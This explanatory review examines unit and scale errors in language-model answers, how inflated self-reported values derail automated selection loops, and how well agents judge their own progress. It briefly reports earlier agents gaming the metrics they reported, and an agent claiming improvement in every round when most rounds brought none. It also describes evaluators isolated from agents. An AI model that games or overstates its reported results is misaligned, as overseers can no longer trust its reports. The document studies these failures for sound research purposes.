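Unit errors may also explain why Gemini had more discrepancies than the other models. If at least eight of its 34 discrepancies were unit errors in portfolio tasks, the remaining 26 or fewer would put it level with the others. Its high count would then be largely due to a single type of error, which a clearer instruction about units might correct. It would not mean that Gemini was generally worse at calculating the value of its plans.

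## Why do language models make unit and scale errors?

In the clearest documented cases, a language model does the arithmetic correctly but leaves out a conversion, so its answer has the right digits but the wrong scale. Researchers found this by changing only the units in a problem and comparing the answers. Most of the models they tested rarely make this error, but a few make it often, even when the question specifies the unit for the answer. What happens inside a model when it makes this error is still conjecture.

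### The same quantity in a smaller unit

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 short word problems with exact answers, then rewrote the numbers without changing their value. For example, 2 meters became 200 centimeters, 0.25 became 25%, and 12 became "twelve". The originals and rewrites made 8,600 prompts. In 1,000 of them, the quantities were in a smaller unit but the question still asked for the answer in the original unit, so a model had to convert either the given numbers or its result.

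Atta-Duncan tested five systems built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three used Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one in a smaller size and two in a larger size at different levels of compression. The other two used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral AI's Mistral Small 4. The table shows how often the systems answered correctly when quantities were in the original unit or a smaller one, and when proportions were written as decimals or percentages.

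| System | Original unit | Smaller unit | Decimal | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 98.0% | 69.9% | 91.6% | 91.4% |

The smaller units made almost no difference to the Qwen systems' accuracy, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 2.6 percentage points and Mistral Small 4's by 28.1. Mistral Small 4 solved 288 of the 1,000 problems only in the original unit and 7 only in the smaller one. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000.

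In one of these problems, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and the task is to find their total length in meters. Mistral correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimeters, but its final line was "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 meters. It changed the name of the unit without dividing the number by 100. A return reported as a percentage instead of a decimal is off by the same factor.

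Almost all of Mistral's errors were in two of the four types of problem.

| Type of problem | Problems | Correct | Wrong | Wrong by a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two volumes | 200 | 98.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Subtracting two distances | 200 | 93.5% | 13 | 12 |
| Multiplying a length by a count | 300 | 44.3% | 167 | 158 |
| Taking a share of a capacity | 300 | 61.0% | 117 | 95 |

Nearly all the extra errors that appeared with the smaller units were errors of scale rather than ordinary arithmetic mistakes. In the problems about a share of a capacity, 22 of the 300 answers (about 7%) were wrong by something other than a power of ten, and Mistral got about 8% of such problems wrong even in their original form.

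Mistral may have skipped the conversion because it showed so little of its working. Its median reply to these problems was 11 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), barely enough for a final line. Its replies to the original versions were about as long, even though the smaller units added a step. GPT-OSS-20B's median reply grew from 32 tokens to 53, and those of the Qwen systems were between 168 and 205. Atta-Duncan did not test whether longer replies would have helped. When a problem contained fractions, Mistral's median reply was 109 tokens, but its accuracy was still 9 points lower than with decimals.

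These results come from a compressed copy of Mistral Small 4 with its reasoning mode switched off, so the full model might do better. But the Qwen systems also ran compressed and without a reasoning mode, and they had no such trouble. The problems are much simpler than those in ConstraintBench, and their language is more uniform than that of real business documents.

When Atta-Duncan rewrote decimals as percentages, no system's score fell by more than 1.4 points. This doesn't rule out that models easily confuse the two when reporting answers, because the change affected how the problem expressed a share, and the answer was always a volume. The portfolio outliers in ConstraintBench concern how a model expressed its answer. A model could be very good at calculating 25% of a tank and still confuse 0.068 with 6.8 when reporting a return.

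### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

One possible cause is that models do not always convert quantities to a common unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied this by asking models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. 110 is much larger than 1.2, but a meter is much longer than a centimeter, so the two lengths are nearly equal.

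Sasaki and colleagues measure how close a comparison is by taking logarithms. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the margin is:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units exactly −2, so the margin is about −0.04, which means the second quantity is larger. A model that converted both lengths to meters would in effect be using the whole margin. A model that relied on rough cues might instead weigh the first quantity's larger number against the second's larger unit.

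The models' accuracy was high when the margin was large but fell sharply when it was close to zero. Reliance on rough cues could produce this pattern, but so could an imprecise conversion, which would also fail most often on close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which formula best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the exact margin explained 69% of the variation in preference, whereas formulas that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%. In close comparisons, where one length was less than about 1.6 times the other, the exact margin explained 2% and the two cues explained 76%.

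They also altered the model's internal activity along directions associated with the two cues, and its answers shifted as predicted. This is better evidence about causes than a formula that fits the answers, because it shows that the model's output depends on something resembling the cues.

It is less clear how much this explains about reported objective values. The seven models in the study were small by current standards, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to name the larger quantity without writing out a conversion. Rough cues should also work well when two quantities are as far apart as 3630 meters and 3630 centimeters, so they do not explain why Mistral swapped one for the other. The study makes it plausible that a model can handle units without converting them, but it does not identify the cause of errors by a factor of 100.

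Some researchers look for the cause in how models split numbers into tokens. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models the same arithmetic in different scripts. Their accuracy fell by an average of 66% to 87% when the digits were not the familiar 0 to 9. For three of the models, the researchers also estimated the effect of tokens separately from the effects of script, operation and prompt. Each additional token per digit was associated with about 18% lower odds of a correct answer.

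The way Mistral splits numbers into tokens is a poor explanation for its error on the carpenter problem. The number 330 is written in ordinary digits, and Mistral multiplied it correctly. If token splitting had caused the error, the digits would probably have been wrong. Atta-Duncan did not vary how the models split numbers and draws no conclusion about it.

### An unexpected unit in the middle of a solution

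A model solving a long problem builds on its own earlier steps, and one of those may be in a different unit from the one the question asks for. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, imitated this by giving 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school math problem and asking them to finish it. In some beginnings, they changed the unit of an intermediate result, for example by writing 3 hours as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. The new number was correct but no longer fitted the rest of the problem. In others, they inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 9 × 4 = 15.

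Each model completed 100 problems of each kind, with and without the change. The table shows how many it got right in each case for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Original → arithmetic mistake | Original → changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| Mistral Large | 97 → 89 | 97 → 96 |
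| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |

Across all 13 models, a changed unit led to an average of about 9 fewer correct answers per 100 problems, and an arithmetic mistake led to 18 fewer. Most of that difference comes from the small models, which were much more likely to continue from a wrong sum. For a large model such as GPT-5.2, the two changes reduced correct answers by about the same number. With only 100 problems, a difference of a few answers could easily be due to chance, and the effect of a changed unit was statistically significant only for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini.

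The individual solutions show that two models can treat the same kind of change very differently. In one problem, a student has 3 hours for her homework and a special project, and the question is how much time remains for the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the planted 10,800 seconds, went back to 180 minutes, and correctly answered 30 minutes. It noticed that the planted number did not fit but misjudged why, calling it incorrect even though 3 hours is exactly 10,800 seconds.

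GPT-4o mini was asked how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows at a rate of four every 10 minutes. The planted step gave the total as 9,600 seconds. The model correctly recalculated the total as 160 minutes, then converted it to seconds and reported 9,600. Its conversion factor and arithmetic were correct, but it answered in seconds when the question asked for minutes.

The windows question stated the unit, but many of the others did not. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that a question such as "How long will it take?" can have a correct answer in hours, minutes or seconds. The scoring compares the final number with a single reference, so if the reference is 160 minutes, an answer of 9,600 seconds would count as wrong even where either unit is acceptable. The true number of errors is therefore probably lower than the table shows. The same problem arises with reported objective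 values when a task does not state the objective's unit.

### How common are unit errors in physics and finance?

Unit errors can be very rare even when a model gets most of its answers wrong. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 520 graduate-level calculation problems about the physics of solids and liquids. The researchers sorted the errors of 17 models by type and found between 0 and 6 unit or dimensional errors per model. The total was 49, compared with 1,672 mathematical or logical errors and 3,763 misuses of a physical concept.

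This count may understate how often these models would make unit errors on other tasks. The models had to answer with a formula that used only the symbols in the problem, and a formula such as 8πM/μ² usually needs no unit conversion. GPT-4o, which sorted the errors, may also have missed some unit errors, particularly in solutions that already contained another error. The table of results may also contain a mistake, because the entries for o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of the eight categories.

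Financial documents create more opportunities for unit errors because their tables may list amounts in thousands or millions. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a question about a company's annual revenue in which the model found the right number but ignored the words "in millions", then accounted for the unit on a second attempt. The paper puts the first error at a factor of 1,000, although ignoring "in millions" would make the answer a million times too small. The example shows that a model can make a unit error on a conversion it is able to do, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

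Error counts in finance are less informative than those in physics, because researchers often don't count unit errors separately. *FinMMDocR* (2025) tests models on long financial documents with charts and tables. Of the 100 errors the researchers examined, only 5 were calculation mistakes made after the model had understood the problem and chosen the right formula. The most common error was misreading the document, which might well include overlooking "in millions" in a table heading, so unit errors could make up more than 5% of the total.

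*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for simple financial calculations such as profit margins and changes in revenue. OpenAI's gpt-5, with minimal reasoning, solved 49 of 50. Ministral 3 8B solved 72 of 100, and the much older Mistral-7B solved 29. The one answer gpt-5 got wrong was an average, which it gave as 24.71 instead of 24.05. Several of the correct answers were percentages, and the scoring would have rejected the decimal form of all but the smallest, so gpt-5 probably never confused the two forms.

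The weaker models made other kinds of mistakes. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, for example giving 11.30 instead of −11.30. Mistral-7B gave earnings of 3.13 per share as 0.32, which looks like a tenfold error, but the digits don't match, so the model must also have miscalculated. Rajpurohit and colleagues do not count unit errors, and these examples show why a rough comparison of sizes would not reliably find them.

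*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer models on changed units while they used code. It took questions about spreadsheets and altered the data in ways that left the correct answer the same. One of the 12 kinds of alteration converted a column to another scale and changed its label to match. Claude Sonnet 5, the least affected of eight models, failed on average 9.1% of the altered tasks whose original versions it had solved. That figure covers all the alterations together, and Shi and colleagues do not list unit changes among the most harmful, which were added rows that the model should ignore and data that it had to piece together from several tables.

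Together, these results suggest that capable models seldom make unit errors in short, well-specified problems. They are weaker evidence about optimization tasks, where a model may have to combine dozens of costs, distances and times into a single reported value. If a model handled each conversion correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would still make at least one mistake in about a quarter of tasks that required 30 conversions.

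### Are unit errors reasoning failures?

Tso and colleagues describe Gemini's portfolio outliers in ConstraintBench as unit errors, not reasoning failures. If reasoning means choosing a plan and doing the arithmetic, the evidence supports that description. Gemini's largest error was off by a factor of almost exactly 100,000, which looks like a correct calculation reported on the wrong scale. Mistral's solution to the carpenter problem was also correct up to the last step.

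*FinMTM* reaches a similar conclusion about calculation errors in finance. Most low-scoring calculations followed coherent reasoning but went wrong because the model had picked the wrong numbers, for example by reading the wrong curve on a chart. Inconsistent units then made the result worse. On this view, the model can reason through the problem but does not keep track of what its numbers stand for.

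However, keeping track of what the numbers stand for is part of solving the problem. The carpenter's total in meters requires a multiplication and a division, and Mistral left out the division. If a model calculated the cost of a delivery plan and left out the fuel, most people would call that a reasoning failure. *Fin-RATE* classes unit and scale errors as financial reasoning failures, along with using the wrong formula. This is only a choice of category, but it shows that the distinction Tso and colleagues draw is not standard.

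The pattern of Mistral's errors is better evidence against a clean separation. With smaller units, it got 4% of the addition and subtraction problems wrong, but 47% of those that involved multiplying by a count or taking a share. If the model had merely been careless about the label on its final answer, one would expect similar rates for both. Its ability to convert seems to depend on what else it has to do. (The problems also differ in their wording and in the size of their numbers, so the operation itself may not be the reason.)

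GPT-4o mini's answer to the windows problem is harder to classify. Every calculation was right, including the conversion, and the model wrote down the correct answer along the way, but its final answer was not in the unit the question specified. A person who did the same in an exam would lose the mark for not answering the question, though one could call this a failure to follow instructions.

Tso and colleagues are therefore right that a model can make a unit error without bad arithmetic or a bad plan, but that does not mean the model reasoned correctly. Gemini may have misunderstood the objective, or it may have made a reasonable choice when the task did not specify a unit.

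A clear instruction about units should help a model that has chosen a different convention, but it may not help one that skips the conversion. In Atta-Duncan's problems, the question named the unit and the prompt required a number followed by a unit. Mistral still got three in ten wrong, while the other four systems were right at least 97% of the time.

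## What does a wrong value do to a loop that selects its own outputs?

A single inflated value can make an automated loop accept a poor solution, discard a better one and keep rejecting good solutions for the rest of its run. A wrong value misleads a person reading one answer about that answer only, but in a loop it also affects what happens to all the other answers. Tso and colleagues warn against trusting self-reported objectives in such loops, although they did not test one. In most published search systems, a program produces the value, but in some a language model still reads it or makes the final choice.

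### How the loop works

A self-judging loop repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes a solution.
2. The model reports a value for it.
3. The loop compares that value with a target or with the best value so far.
4. The loop keeps the solution, asks for a revision, or stops.

Suppose an investor has $100,000 and a wider choice of funds than in the earlier example, and wants an expected return of at least 0.11. The model first proposes portfolio A. Its true return is 0.09, but the model reports it as a percentage, 9.0. The model would next propose portfolio B, which returns 0.12, and report that value correctly.

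If the loop stops at the first solution that meets the target, it stops at A, because 9.0 is greater than 0.11. The model never proposes B, and the investor can expect $9,000 a year instead of $12,000.

If the loop runs for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the best solution, it reaches B but discards it. The table adds two later portfolios, C and D, whose values are reported correctly.

| Round | Portfolio | True return | Reported value | Best so far by reported value | Best so far by true return |
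|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.09 | 9.0 | A | A |
| 2 | B | 0.12 | 0.12 | A | B |
| 3 | C | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | B |
| 4 | D | 0.13 | 0.13 | A | D |

A correctly reported portfolio could displace A only if it returned more than 900% a year. A loop that stops after several rounds without improvement would also stop too early, since nothing appears to improve on A.

Many loops ask the model to improve the best solution so far, so the error also affects which solution the model works on. If the model raises A's true return to 0.10 and reports it correctly, the reported value falls from 9.0 to 0.10, and the loop rejects the improvement. If the model repeats the percentage mistake and reports 10.0, the loop accepts the improvement. The search can therefore improve on A only through solutions that repeat the mistake.

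*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with this structure that writes machine-learning programs. It proposes a program, scores it, records the score, and chooses which program to work on next. Once it has enough first drafts and no bugs to fix, it typically improves the best program so far, and it finally returns the highest-scoring one. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found that a simple greedy agent, which always built on its best result, did nearly as well as the best agent, which used a more elaborate tree search.

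### When does the scale of a value matter?

If the model makes the same scale error in every report, the ranking stays correct, because multiplying every value by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. For example, if the correct values are 0.09 for A and 0.12 for B, a model that always reports percentages gives 9.0 and 12.0, and the loop still selects B.

A loop that stops at a fixed target can fail when the reported values are in the wrong unit. If the target is 0.11 and every report is 100 times too high, the loop accepts any true return of at least 0.0011, or 0.11%. If the target is 11 and the model reports returns as decimals, no realistic portfolio passes, and the loop runs until it has used up its budget. Rules about the size of an improvement can fail in the same way if they use an absolute threshold, such as "stop when the gain is below 0.001". A relative threshold,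 such as 1% of the current value, avoids this because it doesn't depend on the unit.

An error in only some of the reports can also make the ranking wrong. A passes the target if its scale factor is at least 0.11 / 0.09 (about 1.22), and it beats B if the factor is above 0.12 / 0.09 (about 1.33).

| Scale factor of A's report | Reported value | Meets the target of 0.11? | Beats B's 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|
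| 1 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 1.1 | 0.099 | No | No |
| 1.25 | 0.1125 | Yes | No |
| 2.3 | 0.207 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 9.0 | Yes | Yes |

An error by a factor of 2.3, like GPT-5.2-pro's largest in ConstraintBench, is therefore enough to make the loop choose A over B. An error by a factor of 100 leads to the same choice but also keeps later competitors from replacing A, whereas at 2.3 a portfolio with a true return of 0.21 could still replace it.

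The size of the error also matters if the loop chooses which solution to improve at random, with probability proportional to the reported values. Suppose A is competing with nine portfolios that each return 0.12. The loop would pick A about 8% of the time if A's value were reported correctly, but it picks A 89% of the time when the reported value is 9.0.

Some systems use ranks instead of values. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, a research agent from Meta, give the solution with rank r out of N this chance of selection:

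p = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / the sum of the same term over all N solutions

T sets how strongly the system favors the top ranks. With T = 1 and ten solutions, the top-ranked solution has a 10/55 (18%) chance of being selected, whether its value is 0.13 or 9.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose ranks because the scale of the scores varies widely between tasks. Ranks would limit the share of the search that goes to a solution with an inflated value, but A would still rank first when it should rank last.

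Holding several separate competitions can also contain the damage. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity, and a new program has to beat only the current occupant of its cell. In an archive like this, an inflated score would block only one cell. The program with that score would still win at the end, though, because the system returns the program with the highest score overall.

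### Costs, and errors that make a solution look worse

When the objective is to be minimized, the harmful error is an understatement. Suppose a delivery plan costs $48,000 and the model reports 48 because it is counting in thousands. The plan then beats a correctly reported $45,000 plan and meets any realistic budget. Eight of the ten domains in ConstraintBench minimize a quantity such as cost, distance or finish time, so in 160 of the 200 tasks, a value reported too low would make a solution look better than it is.

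Errors in the other direction make a solution look worse. If the model reported 0.0012 for B, the loop would discard the better portfolio or have the model revise it even though it already met the target. This wastes work and can lose a good solution, but it usually does less damage because it removes only one candidate.

Suppose five of the candidates are good enough, and each has an independent 2% chance of being reported far too low. The chance of losing all five this way is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million. But one inflated report on a poor candidate is enough to make the loop select it over all five. The errors also may not be independent. If the model misreports every solution of a certain type, and the good solutions are all of that type, the loop could lose them all at once.

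### How likely is at least one inflated report?

Let q be the chance that a candidate has a badly inflated report. (For a cost, this means a report that is far too low.) If the errors are independent, the chance that a given candidate has no such error is 1 − q, and the chance that none of N candidates has one is (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 2%, this is about 15% for 8 candidates, passes 50% at 35, and reaches 64% at 50. The 2% is illustrative, not a measured rate.

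A longer search can therefore give a worse result. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution, and all inflated reports are too high by the same large factor, so that any of them beats every correct one. If any reports are inflated, the loop returns a candidate with an inflated report. If only one report is inflated, that candidate is on average no better than a random pick. The table shows how far the returned candidate is above the average candidate, in standard deviations of the true values.

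| Candidates | Chance of at least one inflated report | Advantage if all reports are correct | Advantage if 2% are inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| 15 | 26% | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 64% | 2.25 | 0.99 |

With correct reports, 50 candidates give a much better result than 8. With 2% inflated, they give a worse one. The extra candidates improve the best solution available but make the loop less likely to return it. (With several hundred candidates, the result would start to improve again, because the loop would be choosing the best of several inflated candidates.)

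The formula overstates the risk if errors cluster. A model that misreads the objective once may repeat the mistake throughout a run. If 2% of runs had every report inflated by the same factor and the other runs had no inflated reports, the chance that a run was affected would be 2% for any number of candidates, and the ranking within each affected run would still be correct.

### Small random errors and the optimizer's curse

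Selection also inflates values even when no report contains a serious mistake. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each report has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of the true value. The loop picks the report with the highest value. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's value is overstated by an average of about 1.54 × 5% = 7.7%.

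This does not harm the choice, since the candidates are equally good, but the true value will usually be worse than the reported one. The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates and is only about 11% at 50. By contrast, the percentage mistake on portfolio A overstates its value by 9,900%.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzed this effect for business decisions and showed that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimated value even when the estimates are unbiased. A 2026 blog post with the same title traces the term to this paper. The problem was known earlier, and the 2006 paper cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by Brown on biased revenue estimates for investment projects.

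The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options in a correction to their paper, which had understated the effect because of a simulation error. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If the gap is three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. With errors of 5%, a loop would therefore rarely pick the wrong solution when the values differ by 15%.

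The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse does not correct a unit error. Smith and Winkler used a Bayesian analysis, which in its simplest form moves every estimate toward a typical value. If a loop moved each report halfway toward 0.10, B's 0.12 would become 0.11 and A's 9.0 would become 4.55. A would still be far ahead, because moving every report the same fraction of the way toward one value preserves their order.

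Agents that build machine-learning models face the curse even when a program measures every score correctly. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an agent that tries many models on the same validation data, then picks the one with the best score and reports that score. In principle, the score can be much better than the model's performance on new data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final model by its score on separate test data raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Their own system uses one set of data to guide the search and another to choose the final model.

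An optimization problem with fixed data does not need this second dataset, because a program can recompute the value of each solution exactly. If the program uses the right formula, this removes the random errors as well as the large ones.

### Where do existing agents get the deciding number?

None of the research systems described here relies on a value that the model calculated in its own text, as models had to do in ConstraintBench. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) includes an executable evaluator in its definition of an evolutionary coding agent, a system that repeatedly modifies programs and builds on the better ones. A loop that relies only on self-reports is more likely where nobody has written an evaluator, for example when a company asks a general-purpose assistant to keep revising a plan until it meets a target.

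*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to search for mathematical constructions. A language model modifies programs, and separate code, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each one. The higher-scoring programs become the basis for the next ones. The score comes entirely from the separate code, so a misjudgment by the model does not affect it.

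AgenticEvolve gives the model more freedom but keeps the same safeguard. The agent can write and run its own experiments between submissions, so it may misjudge how good its program is. Peng and colleagues count only the formal evaluator's score toward the final choice, and they keep the evaluator and its hidden test cases out of the agent's working directory. A mistaken experiment can waste one of the agent's 30 submissions per search group, but it can't change a program's official score.

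AIRA2 has an explicit rule that agents never report their own metrics. The coordinating program scores each solution in a separate, isolated container, using answers the agent cannot see. Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced the rule because, with earlier agents, some had gamed the metrics they reported, bugs had inflated scores, and unreliable text processing had extracted the wrong number from a program's output.

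In AIDE, the score goes through more steps. The model writes a program that trains a machine-learning system and measures its performance on a validation set that the agent split off itself. A second language model then evaluates the attempt from the plan, the code and the output, according to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In Weco's *AIDE ML*, the public version of the agent, this evaluator is GPT-4o by default, according to the documentation. A fixed rule chooses what to improve next, but the score it uses appears to be one that a language model read from the output.

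This arrangement could break the ranking by mixing scores on different scales. Each attempt has its own measuring code, so one program might print an accuracy of 0.91 and another might print 88, meaning 88%. Unless the second model accounted for the difference, the less accurate program would rank first.

In other systems, a program calculates the score and a language model makes the selection. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted as Evolutionary Optimizers* (2025), Zhao, Wen and Cheong calculate each solution's value with a function, then give the solutions and values to a model that selects which ones to develop. They tell the model to avoid low values and not to pick the same solution too often. In *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 decides which program to develop next, based mainly on a measured score.

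A language model can also write the program that does the scoring. In *Janus* (2026), a model writes a less resource-intensive substitute for the real test. The system then uses results from the real test to adjust the substitute and determine whether to keep it. *MEMENTO* (2026) has a model write several scoring programs, chooses one by a majority vote of language-model judgments, and uses it for the rest of the search. If that program multiplied every score by 100, the ranking would stay the same, but a fixed target score would no longer represent the same level of performance.

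The model's judgment has the most influence in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. A language model chooses the most promising experiment by weighing its metrics, the course of its training and the quality of its plots. A model given a return of 9.0 among values near 0.1 might detect the unit error, which a rule that takes the highest number never would, but the model might also choose that experiment because of its high return. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the chosen experiment several times with different random seeds. Repetition can expose a lucky result, but if the experiment's code reports a percentage instead of a decimal, every repetition will contain the same error.

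## How well do agents judge their own progress in experiments?

Language models judge their own progress poorly when they can't see the result they are trying to improve. In the most direct experiment, an agent claimed that all 54 of its changes to a sign-up page were improvements, but more than half made no improvement. In a study of freight hubs, by contrast, a model made mostly sound decisions about its own plans, probably because it could estimate their costs from the task description. These experiments, like the larger studies of whether agents finish their tasks, test yes-or-no judgments such as "this is better" or "the task is done", so they are only indirect evidence about how often a reported objective value is wrong.

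### An agent that edits a sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent edit a small website to get more visitors to sign up. The agent could change the landing page, the marketing text and the steps of the sign-up process. A simulator took the place of real visitors. It measured whether the page had a clear call to action (such as a sign-up button), the size of the page, the number of steps in the process and the length of the text. It used these to calculate the probability that a visitor would sign up, then counted the sign-ups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. It used the same random numbers in every round of a run, so any change in the count came from changes to the site rather than chance.

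The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret text stored there.

In each round, the agent proposed a change and a judge decided whether to keep it. If the judge rejected the change, the site went back to the last accepted version. The experiment compared three judges:

- **The agent itself.** The loop kept a change whenever the agent had edited the files and given a reason for the edit.
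- **A stronger model.** It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier decisions, but not the number of sign-ups. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that decorative additions could make the page too large.
- **The measured outcome.** The loop kept a change only if the simulator counted more sign-ups than before. It then told the agent how the count had changed.

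Each judge had three runs of six rounds, and the sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The counts of changes in the table are calculated from the rates that Park and Choi report.

| Judge | Changes kept, out of 18 | Kept without improvement | Improvements rejected | Average peak | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
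| The measured outcome | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 30 of them (56%). Letting the agent judge itself therefore amounted to keeping every change, because its claims didn't distinguish the changes that helped from those that didn't.

In one of these runs, the agent's first three changes all increased sign-ups. Removing two unnecessary steps raised them from 33 to 47, rewriting the landing page around its benefits with a clear call to action raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added an endorsement above the button, an email field and a testimonial from a named customer. Each addition is common marketing practice, but together they reduced sign-ups to 91.

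Each "yes" in this loop replaced the previous version of the site. The site gradually got worse, and the loop had no record that an earlier version was better. In a loop that ranks solutions by their reported values, one inflated value can instead block every later solution.

### Why did the stronger model make mistakes?

The stronger model rejected half of the changes, but it often rejected the wrong ones. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits, which made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. It also accepted a short endorsement above the button, which reduced them by 10. It judged that some rewrites had broken links and rejected them, though they would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups. It also rejected the removal of a verification step because this would let in unverified accounts. That objection was sensible, but the simulator counted only sign-ups, and the removal would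 have gained 7.

Park and Choi attribute these mistakes to missing information. The model could work out the page's size and the text's length, but nothing in the files showed how strongly either affected sign-ups, so it had to rely on what usually works in marketing. If they are right, an even more capable model would face the same problem.

The experiment is too small to show how much better than guessing the stronger model was. It accepted 4 of the 10 changes that brought no improvement and 5 of the 8 that did. If it had picked 9 of the 18 at random, it would have accepted 4 or fewer of the unhelpful ones about 32% of the time. The data are compatible with both of Park and Choi's descriptions of the result. They write in one place that the model's decisions leaned in the right direction, and in another that the decisions were effectively unrelated to whether a change helped.

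To test their explanation, they gave the judges a second task in which success was visible in the files. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. They gave every judge this list and measured success as the number of requirements met.

On this task, the stronger model accepted every change that met more requirements and rejected every change that didn't. When the agent judged itself, the loop again kept every change, and half of them brought no improvement. These changes were harmless, since the agent was mostly polishing a page that already met all five requirements. In an earlier version of the experiment, the software cut off part of the stronger model's input, and 17% of the changes the model accepted were useless. After Park and Choi supplied the full files, the edits and the model's earlier decisions, that figure fell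 to zero.

Checking a reported objective value is more like this second task than the first. The ConstraintBench prompt contained all the data needed to calculate a plan's value, so a second model could in principle have recalculated it. But adding up dozens of costs is much harder than checking five visible requirements, so a perfect score on the requirements doesn't show that a model would find an error in the total.

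### Did the agent need to see the numbers?

Unlike the others, the loop with measured outcomes kept only real improvements and showed the agent how much each change had gained or lost. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran three more repetitions in which the simulator's results still determined which changes were kept, but the agent learned only whether its change had been accepted.

The sites finished with 104, 104 and 122 sign-ups, an average of 110. With full feedback they had finished with 92, 117 and 130, an average of 113. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping the right changes. Three repetitions are too few to rule out that the numbers also helped somewhat, and they might help more in a longer run, where the agent would have more time to learn from them.

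In an early version of the experiment, changes stayed on the site even when the judge rejected them, and the final number of sign-ups didn't clearly differ between the judges. An accurate judge helps only if the loop removes the changes that the judge rejects.

### How far can these results be trusted?

The zero in the table for measured outcomes is guaranteed, because a rule that keeps a change only when sign-ups rise can't keep one that fails to raise them. For the same reason, the final count must equal the peak. The experiment was needed to measure how often the other two judges were wrong and how many sign-ups each loop ended with.

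The differences in sign-ups are based on three runs per judge, and each run developed differently. One run in which the agent judged itself ended with 91 sign-ups, while the worst run with measured outcomes ended with 92. Park and Choi call the work a pilot and do not claim that the order of the three averages would hold in a larger experiment. They also tested only one agent model and one stronger model.

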